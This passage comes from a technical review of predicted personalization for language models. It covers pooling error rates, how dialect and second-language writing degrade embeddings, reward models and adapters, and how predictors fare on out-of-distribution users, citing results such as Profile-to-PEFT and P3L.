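Mean pooling, which keeps only the average of the $w_i$, loses these products, because positive and negative features cancel out.

For example, suppose one feature measures how much more formal the first response in a pair is than the second. One user judged two pairs with values of 1.34 and -1.34, and another judged two with values of 0.22 and -0.22. Both averages are zero, but the first user's pairs differed sharply in formality, so that user's choices reveal a lot about their taste. In Young's calculation with these values, the correct posterior variance is 0.30 for the first user and 0.94 for the second. An encoder that receives only the average has to give both users the same variance, which will be too high for the first user, too low for the second, or both.

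With a single feature, the average cost of this mistake has a simple form. The encoder can do no better than assume a typical value for the mean of the squared features. The actual value varies around it with a variance proportional to $1/n$, and the KL divergence grows with the square of the deviation. For the feature Young uses, this gives

$$\text{gap} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{8n(1+\alpha)^2}$$

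where $\alpha$ is proportional to $n$, so the gap approaches $1/(8n)$ as examples accumulate. This covers only the error in the variance of the posterior, not the error in its mean. Second-order pooling, which averages the products $w_i w_i^\top$, improves the rate to $1/n^2$. It also needs a larger summary: for 64 features, 2,080 numbers instead of 64.

| Examples | Gap with mean pooling, nats | Gap with second-order pooling, nats | Ratio |
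|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0389 | 0.0240 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.0082 | 0.0016 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.0052 | 0.00053 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 0.0014 | 0.000028 | 49.5 |

The measurements in the table are for three features. The gap is largest for users with few examples, who also benefit least from better pooling. Better pooling makes the gap 50 times smaller for someone with 500 examples, but reduces it by less than half for someone with ten.

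Young also finds an error that does not shrink with more data. In this Gaussian model, the correct uncertainty depends on which questions a user has answered and not on the answers. The encoder computes its uncertainty from a summary that includes the answers, so the uncertainty wrongly varies with them. In a trained network, this variation was about as large with 1,000 examples as with five. The result may not apply to preference choices, because in a Bradley-Terry model the answers do affect the correct uncertainty. Young also notes that the answers can carry useful information when a network trains on many different kinds of task.

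For personalization, the pattern across users matters more than the rates. Even with ten examples, the gap from mean pooling is only about 0.04 nats, whereas Cremer and colleagues measured amortization gaps of more than one nat on images. In addition, VPL and GPO combine examples by attention instead of a plain average, and Young leaves open whether attention can recover the missing products.

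## Users who write in unusual ways

Averaging a user's examples discards information about the user. The earlier step that turns each example from text into numbers can also lose information. Most predictors use an embedding model with fixed weights for this step, and Profile-to-PEFT also uses a language model to summarize the user's history first. If either model handles a dialect or second-language English badly, the later steps work from a distorted description of the user.

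Predictors differ in how much of the user's writing they use. GPO uses survey questions and answers, so a user's writing style doesn't affect its predictions. In VPL, language models write the responses that the user compares, and the user's words can appear only in the prompts. Profile-to-PEFT and the on-device hypernetwork of Augenstein and colleagues rely much more on text the user wrote, so they are the most exposed to amortization gaps for users who write in unusual ways.

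### Users whom the reading stage cannot tell apart

Let $x_u$ be everything user $u$ has supplied, $R$ the reading stage and $f_\theta$ the rest of the predictor. The predicted adaptation is

$$\hat{a}_u = f_\theta\big(R(x_u)\big)$$

Two users with the same reading get the same adaptation, and, as with matching profile embeddings in Profile-to-PEFT, a larger hypernetwork does not help. The best possible output for everyone with reading $s$ is a compromise:

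$$f^*(s) = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_u(a)\ \big|\ R(x_u) = s\big]$$

Suppose the system assigns the same reading to 100 users. Eighty of them want their emails drafted in standard English, coded as +1, and 20 want them drafted in their own dialect, coded as -1. The single output that minimizes their average squared error is 0.6. The squared error is then 0.16 for each of the 80 and 2.56 for each of the 20, or 16 times as much.

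Per-user fitting can separate the two groups because it computes the loss on the original texts, which differ between the groups. The error is therefore part of the amortization gap.

Fitting on dialect text has its own difficulty, though. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared the gradients that pairs of texts produce in nine base models. When the pair was the same reasoning problem in Standard American English and in African American Language (AAL, often called AAVE), the gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Deleting 15 percent of the characters at random had about the same effect as changing the dialect. With only a few texts from an AAL writer, much of what is learned in fitting would probably be the dialect, and less would be the person's other habits. That helps if the system has to write as this person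 would, but helps less if it has to learn which answers they prefer.

Two users' embeddings are rarely identical, so the limit is usually a matter of degree. A network can learn to amplify a small difference between them if that difference matters for enough training users. But a written summary can remove the difference altogether, since "Asks about recipes and football" could describe both someone who writes in Singapore English and someone who writes in textbook English.

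Current chat models may well lose such features when they write summaries, because their training pushes them toward standard English. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measured how often replies from OLMo-2-7B, an open model, matched the user's style. The rate for informal style fell from 0.413 before post-training to 0.009 after preference training, and the rate for British spelling from 0.171 to 0.058. These figures are for replies, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries.

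The reading stage can also be trained. Augenstein and colleagues first train theirs to give different users distant vectors, based on the language characteristics of their texts. They then train it together with the rest of the hypernetwork, so the final loss can also correct what it extracts. This removes the bottleneck of a frozen reading stage, but they do not report whether it helps people who write in a dialect. Even when the hypernetwork can tell two users apart, it still has to learn what each of them needs.

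### Predicting an author's style from three abstracts

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction on differences in writing style. The system receives three abstracts by a computer scientist and an outline of a fourth paper, and must write the fourth abstract in that author's style.

STAR, a frozen model trained to recognize authors, turns each of the three abstracts into a vector. The system projects these vectors to 128 dimensions and averages them. A feed-forward network then outputs either a steering vector or a rank-8 LoRA adapter for three middle layers of Qwen3-4B. The language model receives only the outline, so any information about the author has to pass through the predicted vector or adapter. Training minimizes the loss on the author's real abstract.

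The training data came from 203 authors with about six papers each, all written before modern language models could have produced them. Popp and colleagues tested the system on one held-out paper from each of these authors and on 328 new authors. They measured style with a classifier that compares a generated abstract with known ones and predicts the most likely author. They also had a language model choose between the generated abstract and the real one.

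| Method | Known authors: identified, % | Known authors: preferred to real, % | New authors: identified, % | New authors: preferred to real, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author information | 31.0 | 97.9 | 22.9 | 97.4 |
| Three abstracts in the prompt | 28.1 | 91.5 | 18.3 | 90.2 |
| One shared adapter, abstracts in the prompt | 49.8 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 39.0 |
| Predicted steering vector | 35.0 | 89.6 | 28.4 | 87.5 |
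| Predicted LoRA adapter | 36.5 | 91.3 | 31.4 | 95.5 |
| Author's real abstract | 53.2 | – | 41.5 | – |

Readers need the first and last rows to interpret the others. The classifier identified the author of a real abstract 53.2 percent of the time, against 0.5 percent by chance. It was right 31.0 percent of the time for abstracts that the base model wrote from the outline alone, with no access to the author's style. Authors tend to return to the same topics, which means that much of the apparent style in this measure comes from topic.

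In a further check, the shared adapter wrote up other people's papers in the target author's style, and the classifier attributed only 0.3 percent of the results to that author. Either the classifier cannot recognize a style on an unfamiliar topic, or the adapter cannot reproduce it on one. STAR's vectors may mix style and topic in the same way. If so, the hypernetwork could not distinguish someone who writes unusually about common topics from everyone else who writes about them.

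The predicted adapter gained 5.5 points for known authors (11 of 203 abstracts) and 8.5 points for new ones (28 of 328), measured from the level that topic alone can explain. It is encouraging that the gain persisted for new authors, but Popp and colleagues did not check whether each adapter was specific to its author. A general shift from the model's default style toward human writing could explain some of the gain.

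The study doesn't measure an amortization gap either. Its fine-tuned baseline is one adapter for all authors, because about five abstracts per person were too few to fit separate adapters. The closest comparison is with steering vectors that the researchers computed for each author by subtracting the model's activations on its own neutral abstract from its activations on the real one. These identified 34.5 percent of known authors, one abstract fewer than the predicted vectors. Yet the two sets of vectors were almost perpendicular, which is another reason to compare losses rather than adaptations.

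### What embedding models keep and what they discard

General-purpose embedding models aim to give texts with the same meaning similar vectors. Yang tested this with EmbeddingGemma, using rules to rewrite standard sentences in five varieties of English, including AAL, Indian and Singapore English. The average cosine similarity between a sentence and its rewritten version was above 0.98 for every variety. It was 0.92 between real AAL tweets and standard versions written by people. Unrelated texts had a similarity of 0.41.

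For vectors of length one, a similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.2, and 0.41 to a distance of 1.09. A rule-based change of dialect therefore moves a text's vector less than a fifth as far as a change of subject. This makes it easier to predict which topics someone likes, because dialect hardly interferes, but harder to predict how they write, because most of the variation in the vectors is about something else.

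Language models better retain the difference between AAL and standard English. In nine models, a linear classifier could identify a reasoning problem's dialect from the internal activations with at least 99 percent accuracy. A predictor that reads text through such a model could therefore have access to dialect, although the summary or single vector it receives may not include that information.

Some embedding models are designed to capture style. *IDIOLEX* (2026) presents one and tests it on translations of the same sentences into 26 varieties of Arabic. Its embeddings were most similar for sentences from the same country, less similar for sentences from the same region, and least similar for sentences from different regions. Since the meaning was the same throughout, the model must have picked up linguistic form. In preliminary tests by Popp and colleagues, the author-recognition model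 STAR worked better than a general-purpose embedding model.

Other changes in wording move the embeddings too much. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) reworded search questions, trying to keep the answer the same, and measured how often two embedding models still ranked a passage with the answer among the top five. The average relative drop was 16.7 percent for one model and 13.3 percent for the other. The drop was 18.5 percent for typing errors and 19.6 percent for machine translation into Afrikaans and back, but only 6.5 percent for greater politeness. People checked a sample of the questions and found that about 95 percent still had the same answer, so changed meanings explain only a small part of the loss.

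Back-translation produces slightly odd phrasing like that in second-language writing, though it is not a dialect. If retrieval is poor, the two past items that Profile-to-PEFT adds to a profile could be the wrong ones. Tan and colleagues report that all the embedding models they tried beat the non-personalized baseline, but it is not possible to tell from an average over users whether those who write in unusual ways also benefited.

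On the English datasets of *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026), embedding models scored an average of 8.4 points lower when the benchmark altered the texts. Changing the language caused the largest drops, particularly for models trained only on English. Within three model families, larger models lost about as much as smaller ones.

People who speak two languages often mix them in one sentence, which linguists call code-switching. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026), mixing Japanese into English queries cut one embedding model's search-ranking score from 60.17 to 25.75. This was an extreme case, but average scores also fell across models, tasks and language pairs. A language model wrote the mixed queries.

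There is less evidence on low-resource languages, which have little text for training. Yang translated the standard versions of the tweets into six languages, including Khmer and Yoruba. The translations' similarity to the originals ranged from 0.53 to 0.87, and the low end is not far above the similarity between unrelated texts. When similarity is that low, two users who ask for the same thing in different languages can appear to have different interests.

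An embedding model can cause prediction errors by giving nearly the same vector to people whose writing differs, or distant vectors to people whose preferences agree. Per-user fitting avoids both problems because it doesn't use these vectors, but it still depends on how well the shared language model processes the text.

### Reward models and African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The prompts and responses were also translated into African American Language (AAL) using rules that AAL speakers had checked. The reward models chose the better response in about 78 percent of the original pairs and were on average four percentage points less accurate on the translated ones. The drop in accuracy ranged from one to seven points and was statistically significant for 12 of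 the 17 models.

All 17 models also scored standard responses higher than the same responses in AAL, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. When the prompt was in AAL, the models still scored standard responses higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

The results differed on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly social media posts. Six models significantly preferred the standard version, nine preferred the AAL version and two showed no clear preference. The posts were not answers to prompts, so they are unusual input for a reward model. The translated responses have a weakness too, since the models may have penalized awkward phrasing produced by the translation rules as well as the dialect.

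Yang later tested ten reward models with the question in either dialect, keeping the same standard answer. Eight showed a significant difference, but the effects were at most 0.25 standard deviations, and their direction varied with the type of task. This does not conflict with the earlier study, which changed the dialect of the responses, whereas Yang changed only that of the question. Together, the studies suggest that the dialect of the response affects a reward model's score more than the dialect of the question does.

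For a personalized system, the loss of accuracy is more serious than a uniform penalty. The predicted choice depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so a uniform penalty matters only when the responses differ in dialect, for example when someone wants help with lyrics in AAL and the system has to choose between a standard draft and an AAL one.

The four-point loss occurs even when both responses are in AAL. If a provider builds a personalized reward model on a base model with this problem, the error would occur whether the latent vector is predicted or fitted, so it would not add to the amortization gap.

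### Answers to people who write non-standard English

The language model that the adapter modifies may also work less well for these users. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), models performed an average of 10 percent worse on problems written in AAL than on the same problems in standard English. Yang still found a gap of 3.09 percentage points in newer models. Random typing errors and translations into other languages lowered scores on the same problems by 0.04 to 1.23 points, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the loss. Splitting the text into single characters, to bypass any bias in how models divide words, did not close the gap.

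Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, asked email assistants for the same information or action in several varieties of English. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the language model, success rates changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Variety | Questions about emails | Conversations that require tools | Office email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | -3.9 | -14.7 | -1.9 |
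| Singapore English | -2.6 | -8.7 | -7.0 |
| Black South African English | -2.7 | 0.0 | -0.7 |
| Nigerian English | -2.7 | -6.8 | -0.4 |

The drops for email questions are all statistically significant. The tool test had only 50 conversations, so its figures are imprecise. For example, the 95 percent interval for Indian English runs from -25.3 to -4.7. The rewriting program inserted every dialect feature it could, so the texts are a worst case rather than a sample of how people write.

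Most of the loss on email questions came after the search. Averaged over the four varieties, accuracy fell by 3.0 points, but the share of searches that found the right email fell by only 0.9 points. The assistant often had the evidence and still answered wrongly. An adapter trained on a user's history might correct these errors if it taught the model how that person phrases requests, but Chen and colleagues did not test any remedy.

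Second-language English has a smaller but widespread effect. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of proficiency and collected answers from 34 open models. They rated the requests on four-point scales for qualities such as vocabulary and mechanics, which covers spelling and punctuation. For each extra point on one of these scales, answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

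Part of this effect comes from differences in what the requests mean. One scale was for content, and the instructions for its lowest level asked for vague or off-topic ideas, so worse answers to those requests are expected. The effect of mechanics is better evidence that language alone matters, and it persisted when Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings.

The answers reflected the organization and vocabulary of the request, though they did not copy its spelling mistakes. Someone who uses simple, loosely organized English to ask for a cover letter therefore tends to get a simpler, less organized letter. A predictor that treats these features of the request as signs of the style the user prefers could reinforce this.

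### Preferences inferred from the way someone writes

A system misreads a user when it infers the wrong preferences from their words or choices. It can also stereotype them by assigning them preferences that other people with the same dialect have, even if it understands their words.

Dialect can be real statistical evidence of a user's preferences, which makes stereotyping harder to identify. Suppose 70 percent of training users with a certain dialect prefer informal replies, and everyone chooses the style they prefer 90 percent of the time. For a new user with this dialect and no recorded choices, exact inference gives a 70 percent probability that they prefer informal replies. If the user then chooses the formal reply twice, the odds fall from $7/3$ to $7/3 \times (1/9)^2$, and the probability falls to 2.8 percent.

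The initial guess is wrong for 30 percent of these users, but that error comes from the prior. Amortization adds to that error only if a predictor still relies on the dialect after two clear choices to the contrary. None of the studies below varies the number of choices in this way, and all of them test ordinary chat models instead of trained predictors.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, separated dialect from other signs of identity. They asked seven chatbots to recommend universities and neighborhoods, then measured what share of the students or residents there belonged to the user's racial group. Stating one's race shifted the recommendations strongly. Mentioning things associated with a group, such as an organization that serves it, had a smaller but consistently significant effect. Dialect alone had a minimal effect that was only occasionally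 significant.

The chatbots' explanations differed more than their recommendations. All users described the same concern about costs, but when only the dialect varied, the chatbots emphasized part-time work more for Black users and lenient admission standards more for Hispanic users.

Studies with more natural conversations find larger effects, but they do not isolate the effect of language. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations from PRISM before fixed questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and salaries. In some of these areas, two models' answers differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. The differences were often small, and the largest average salary gap was just over $400. The conversations also differed in topic, and some users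 may have stated their identity outright, so the experiment cannot fully support the title's claim about the way people talk.

A model can infer a user's demographic traits from topic alone. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built conversations from fixed templates, varying only the foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. All three models they tested made such inferences from stereotyped topics, and for some groups the models did so even after the user had stated a different identity.

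Models may give second-language writers worse answers when they recognize them as such. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, collected prompts and annotations from 124 people and found that answer quality for non-native speakers fell further when the model recognized, or was told, that they were not native speakers.

A predictor that learns from a user's own texts is particularly prone to the stereotype that people want replies written the way they write. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several varieties compared replies in a user's style with replies in a style meant for an assistant. They criticized the user-like replies for informal or exaggerated features,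 such as "youse". An adapter that imitates the user's dialect may therefore be suitable for drafting their messages but not for answering their questions.

### From dialect to adapter

No known study tests how a user's dialect affects the quality of the adapter that a network predicts from their writing. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) comes closest. Its hypernetwork outputs LoRA adapters for different dialects, but its input is a list of numbers describing the dialect's grammatical features, so it does not have to recognize the dialect from the user's text, which is the step most likely to fail. Popp and colleagues do produce an adapter from a person's text, but only for people who write formal scientific English.

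The claim that unusual writers get worse predicted adapters is therefore an inference from tests of separate components. There is good evidence that many of them would get worse results from the whole system, because the shared language model already works less well for them. It is less certain that they also have a larger amortization gap. Embedding models lose or distort information that per-user fitting could use, but with only a few texts, fitting might learn little beyond the user's dialect.

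## Users unlike anyone in the training population

Unlike rare users, who have a little influence on a predictor's training, an out-of-distribution user resembles nobody in the training population. The predictor was therefore never trained to produce a suitable adaptation for anyone like them. Giving rare users more weight during training cannot help this person, because there are no examples of similar users to weight.

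The two-taste population, where every taste is +1 or -1, shows the difference. Suppose a new user has taste -3 and gives five answers that average -3. Exact inference outputs -1, the nearest taste in its prior, and further answers would not change this. The best straight-line predictor also happens to output -1. A per-user fit that ignores the population outputs -3, which is correct.

The error here comes from the prior, not from amortization. A more flexible predictor could output almost anything, because only about one training user in five million gives five answers with such a low average. Two networks with the same training loss may therefore produce very different outputs for this user. Since the prior is wrong for this user, plain per-user fitting is a more informative comparison than an optimizer with the same prior.

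A user can be out of distribution in the data the predictor receives, in what they want, or in both. A marine biologist may have a profile unlike any in the training data and still rate kettles the way everyone does. Another user may have an ordinary profile but want something that no training user wanted, in which case nothing in the input shows that they are unusual.

### Guarantees for new users and the step that fails

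Meta-learning theory studies systems that learn from many tasks how to handle a new one. Here each user is a task. Suppose a provider trains a predictor $f$ on $N$ random users from a population $\mathcal{U}$, with $n$ examples each. Let $\ell_u(f)$ be the expected loss on new data from user $u$, and $\hat\ell_u(f)$ the loss on the recorded examples. The expected loss on a new user is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}[\ell_u(f)] = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \hat\ell_{u_i}(f)}_{\text{training loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}[\ell_u(f)] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_{u_i}(f)}_{\text{error from sampling users}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(\ell_{u_i}(f) - \hat\ell_{u_i}(f)\big)}_{\text{error from sampling data}}$$

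The error from sampling users arises because the $N$ training users may not be typical of the population. For a predictor chosen in advance, this error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the loss varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error is typically about 0.05 with 100 users and 0.005 with 10,000. The error from sampling data arises because each person's recorded examples may not be typical of that person, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. A trained predictor can fit chance patterns in both samples, so bounds for trained predictors also include a factor that grows with the predictor's flexibility.

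*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) proves results of this kind for learners in an "environment" of related tasks. A set of hypotheses that works well on enough training tasks will also work well on new tasks from the same environment. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* gives bounds on the number of tasks, and of examples per task, that this requires. According to *Learning Model Bias* (2019), a system that learns $N$ tasks together needs at most on the order of $a + b/N$ examples per task in suitable environments. The $b$ examples needed to learn what the tasks have in common are divided among all of them, but each task still needs $a$ examples of its own. If each user is a task, $a$ is 10 and $b$ is 10,000, a single user would need about 10,010 examples, each of 1,000 users would need about 20, and each of a million users would still need about 10.

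The result closest to predicted personalization comes from Scott, Zakerinia and Lampert (2023). In *PeFLL*, they turn each data point on a person's device into a vector, average the vectors, and pass the average to a hypernetwork that outputs a complete model for that person. They prove a bound that extends from the devices seen in training to future ones. During training they compute the average from small batches, and this also trains the hypernetwork for users who have little data.

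These guarantees require the new user to come from $\mathcal{U}$. If they come from a different population $\mathcal{V}$, the expected loss gains the term

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{V}}[\ell_u(f)] - \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}}[\ell_u(f)]$$

which contains neither $N$ nor $n$. More training users make the estimate of the average loss over $\mathcal{U}$ more precise, but that is the wrong average for this person. The gap that Shu and colleagues measured between training and test images did not include this term, since both sets came from the same source.

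The average loss over $\mathcal{U}$ limits how high the loss can be for a rare group of users. If the average is $L$ and losses are never negative, a group that makes up a share $p$ of the population has an average loss of at most $L/p$. For example, a predictor that gets 4 percent of all choices wrong can get at most 80 percent wrong for a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. The average sets no limit for out-of-distribution users, because their share $p$ is zero.

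Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, bound the excess loss of a method that learns one starting point for all tasks and adjusts it to a new task with a gradient step. This is closer to refining a prediction than to using it unchanged. If the new task is one of the training tasks and the loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upward in every direction, the excess loss is at most on the order of $1/(Nn)$. For an unseen task, the bound also depends on the total variation distance between its data and the training tasks' data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions.

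If two users judge the same pairs and never contradict themselves, the total variation distance between them is one minus the share of pairs on which they agree. Someone with a low support rate is therefore far from most training users. But the measure is crude for text, because two film fans with identical tastes are at the maximum distance of 1 if they have never judged the same film. The bound identifies the assumption that fails, but it can't be used to predict how badly a real predictor will do. Wu and colleagues, who extend amortized inference to a whole family of models, likewise aim only at unseen cases that are "sufficiently similar" to the training ones.

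*Personalized Federated Learning using Hypernetworks* (2021) reports good generalization even to users whose data differ from those of every user in training. But the method stores a separate vector for each user, and Scott and colleagues point out that it must find a new user's vector by optimization. Its success is therefore not evidence that a single forward pass would be enough.

### Isolated profiles

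Tan and colleagues tested Profile-to-PEFT on users whose profiles were unlike those in the training data, using ten tasks from two benchmarks, LaMP and LongLaMP. In three tasks, the model chooses from fixed answers: which of two papers a researcher will cite, which category an author's news article belongs to, and which tag a user will give a film. In a fourth, it predicts the star rating of a user's product review. In the other six, it writes news headlines, paper titles, tweets, abstracts, Reddit posts or reviews as the user would.

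The random split has 200 test users in most tasks. Users were grouped by profile embedding, and test users were sampled from every group in proportion to its size. The out-of-distribution split tests on users from small, isolated clusters of profiles. Each cluster was scored by its distance from the others divided by one plus its size, and the clusters with the highest scores were excluded from training.

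The table compares the base model without personalization, adapters fitted to each user (OPPU), and predicted adapters. The first three rows show accuracy, the fourth shows the average error in stars (lower is better), and the rest show ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap.

| Task | Random: none | Random: fitted | Random: predicted | Held out: none | Held out: fitted | Held out: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
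| Citations | .519 | .531 | .583 | .568 | .556 | .576 |
| News categories | .653 | .781 | .716 | .579 | .558 | .624 |
| Film tags | .345 | .391 | .442 | .449 | .471 | .543 |
| Product ratings (error) | .452 | .281 | .383 | .465 | .198 | .258 |
| Headlines | .121 | .167 | .160 | .164 | .200 | .210 |
| Paper titles | .465 | .468 | .490 | .455 | .468 | .481 |
| Tweets | .376 | .353 | .442 | .392 | .379 | .473 |
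| Abstracts | .267 | .341 | .314 | .267 | .326 | .301 |
| Reddit posts | .283 | .208 | .284 | .284 | .209 | .284 |
| Reviews | .212 | .266 | .247 | .204 | .247 | .220 |

On the held-out clusters, predicted adapters did better than fitted ones in seven of the ten tasks, and their average accuracy in the three classification tasks was .581, against .528 for fitted adapters. They did worse on product ratings, with an error of .258 stars against .198 over 217 predictions. Fitted adapters also did better on abstracts and reviews on both splits.

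Prediction's lead over per-user fitting in average accuracy was only .012 on the random split. The lead was larger for unfamiliar users, but nearly all of the increase comes from one task, news categories, in which fitting got worse. Fitting's accuracy on that task fell from .781 to .558, below the level without personalization, although per-user fitting uses only the user's own history and should not be affected by whether other users are similar. Without that task, prediction leads by about .05 on both splits. Each split had only 32 news users, so a few unusual histories could have caused the drop.

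The fitted adapters are also a weak reference. In four tasks, they did worse on the held-out clusters than no personalization. Tan and colleagues fitted them directly to the base model, so each adapter had to learn both the task and the user's habits from a single history, while the hypernetwork had learned the tasks from many other people. With a smaller, three-billion-parameter base model, the rating result reversed. The error was .635 stars for fitted adapters, .239 for predicted ones, and .387 for a single shared adapter trained without information about users. The shared adapter beat the fitted ones, which suggests that part of prediction's advantage comes from better training on the task.

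Putting the user's full history into the prompt is a cleaner control because it requires no fitting and does not depend on the training users. Prediction was more accurate than this method by .005 on the random split and .006 on the held-out clusters. In text generation, prediction was .012 ahead on the random split but .008 behind on the held-out clusters. On ratings, it was .039 stars behind on the random split but .032 ahead on the held-out clusters. These differences show no large average loss for people with isolated profiles.

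Users with isolated profiles don't necessarily have unusual preferences. Without personalization, the base model was more accurate on the held-out users (.532) than on the random ones (.505), so the held-out users' choices were, if anything, easier to predict. But predicted adapters improved accuracy less for the held-out users (.049) than for the random ones (.075). The difference was larger for citations, where the gains were .008 and .064.

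Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate longer responses from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the user. In this test, the hypernetwork received ready-made descriptions of people's demographics and personality. For replies on Reddit, predicted adapters scored 2.21 on the random split and 2.15 on the held-out clusters, while the base model scored 1.71 and 1.58. For reactions to news articles, predicted adapters scored 2.03 and 1.65, while the base model scored 1.86 and 1.55. All of these scores are low, and the held-out group for news reactions had only ten people.

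These averages could hide severe prediction failures for some users. An accuracy of .543 on film tags could mean 54 percent for everyone, or 90 percent for half of the users and about 19 percent for the rest. For most tasks, even results for each user would not show which is true, because there is too little test data per person. The 200 held-out users in the rating task supplied 217 test reviews, about one each, which is too few to tell a bad adapter from a single wrong guess. Only the news task had enough data, with about 35 articles per user.

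### How much depends on the user's own profile

Tan and colleagues also compared users with short and long histories in three tasks. Predicted adapters stayed close to fitted ones at every history length and beat the other methods, even for users with very sparse histories.

They then changed what the hypernetwork received for users in the held-out clusters:

| Input | Accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Rating error |
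|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and retrieved items | .581 | .326 | .258 |
| Summary only | .562 | .313 | .304 |
| Retrieved items only | .538 | .298 | .405 |
| Full history, no summary | .541 | .302 | .392 |
| A random user's profile | .570 | .304 | .276 |
| A shuffled profile | .535 | .307 | .322 |
| No adapter | .532 | .294 | .465 |

The summary contributes most of the useful information. An embedding of the full history works less well, probably because one vector cannot hold much of a long text.

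When the hypernetwork was given a random user's profile, the adapters kept almost four fifths of their gain in classification accuracy and nine tenths of their gain on ratings, but only a third of their gain in text generation. Most of the improvement in classification and ratings therefore does not depend on whose profile the hypernetwork gets. One explanation is that any profile reveals the task. The instruction to the embedding model also describes the task, so the hypernetwork can output a good adapter for film tagging without using anything specific to the person.

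A predictor can score well on unfamiliar users by giving them a sensible generic adapter, which is a good fallback but not personalization. Tan and colleagues found that shuffling reduced performance more than swapping in a random user's profile. This may be because shuffling also removed clues about the task, but they do not specify what they shuffled.

The choice of embedding model affected ratings more than the choice between prediction and fitting did. Across five embedding models, the rating error on the held-out clusters ranged from .258 to .391 stars, and the largest model had the highest error. Accuracy varied less, from .557 to .581. The best accuracy came from the model that Tan and colleagues had used to find the isolated clusters, so its embeddings were useful inputs even though they placed these users as outliers.

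### Users with unseen goals

A more direct test leaves a preference out of training instead of a type of profile. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) does this with simulated control tasks. In one, a robot arm can reach for any of four targets. In another, a car can drive fast, keep to the right-hand lane or avoid collisions. Each simulated user cares about one of these goals. The researchers trained the system on users representing every goal but one, then gave it 30 choices from a user with the missing goal.

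They compared VPL with their own method, P3L, which does not train an encoder to infer a user's taste. P3L turns each recorded movement, or trajectory, into a vector and takes the difference between the preferred and the rejected one in every training pair. It then extracts the main directions in which these differences vary and keeps each direction in both orientations, $w$ and $-w$. A new user's reward function is a weighted average of the directions, with weights

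$$k_i \propto \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(A \succ B)}\big[\log \sigma\big(w_i^\top(\phi(A) - \phi(B))\big)\big]\Big)$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding of a trajectory and the average runs over the user's choices of $A$ over $B$. A direction gets more weight if it makes those choices more probable. One version of P3L uses the identities of the training users, as VPL does, and the other works with anonymous choices. The table shows the percentage of the new user's choices that each method predicted, averaged over five training runs.

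| Goal missing from training | VPL | P3L, known identities | P3L, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: target 1 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| Arm: target 2 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Arm: target 3 | 0 | 100 | 77 |
| Arm: target 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Car: speed | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Car: right-hand lane | 68 | 92 | 90 |
| Car: no collisions | 60 | 84 | 70 |

VPL's accuracy for the arm averaged 42 percent, but ranged from 100 percent for one user to zero for another. It scored zero for the second user in all five runs, which means it consistently ranked the pairs in reverse, probably because it applied preferences learned from users with conflicting goals.

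The missing goal may not have caused VPL's failure with the arm. When all four goals were in the training data, VPL still predicted only 52 percent of choices, compared with 55 percent for a model without personalization. The car results are better evidence that a missing goal hurts VPL, because its average fell from 67 percent for known goals to 43 percent for missing ones. In two harder simulations, VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers during training. Kalra and colleagues call this posterior collapse, but it is a numerical breakdown, different from the collapse that Kim and Kim observed.

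P3L's success probably depends on how the goals are related. Because it keeps both orientations of each direction, it can represent someone who wants the opposite of a training user. Some combination of the directions learned from three targets can probably also represent a fourth. Neither of these would help a user who cared about something that never varied in the training choices, such as how quietly the arm moves.

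Accuracy on these tests was also a poor guide to how well the arm performed. Kalra and colleagues trained a controller on each predicted reward function and scored it by the user's real goal. With VPL, the controller scored 21.6 for the user whose choices VPL always predicted wrongly and 17.5 for the user whose choices it always predicted correctly. Some targets may be easier to reach than others, and each user had only 15 test pairs.

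### Training on more kinds of users

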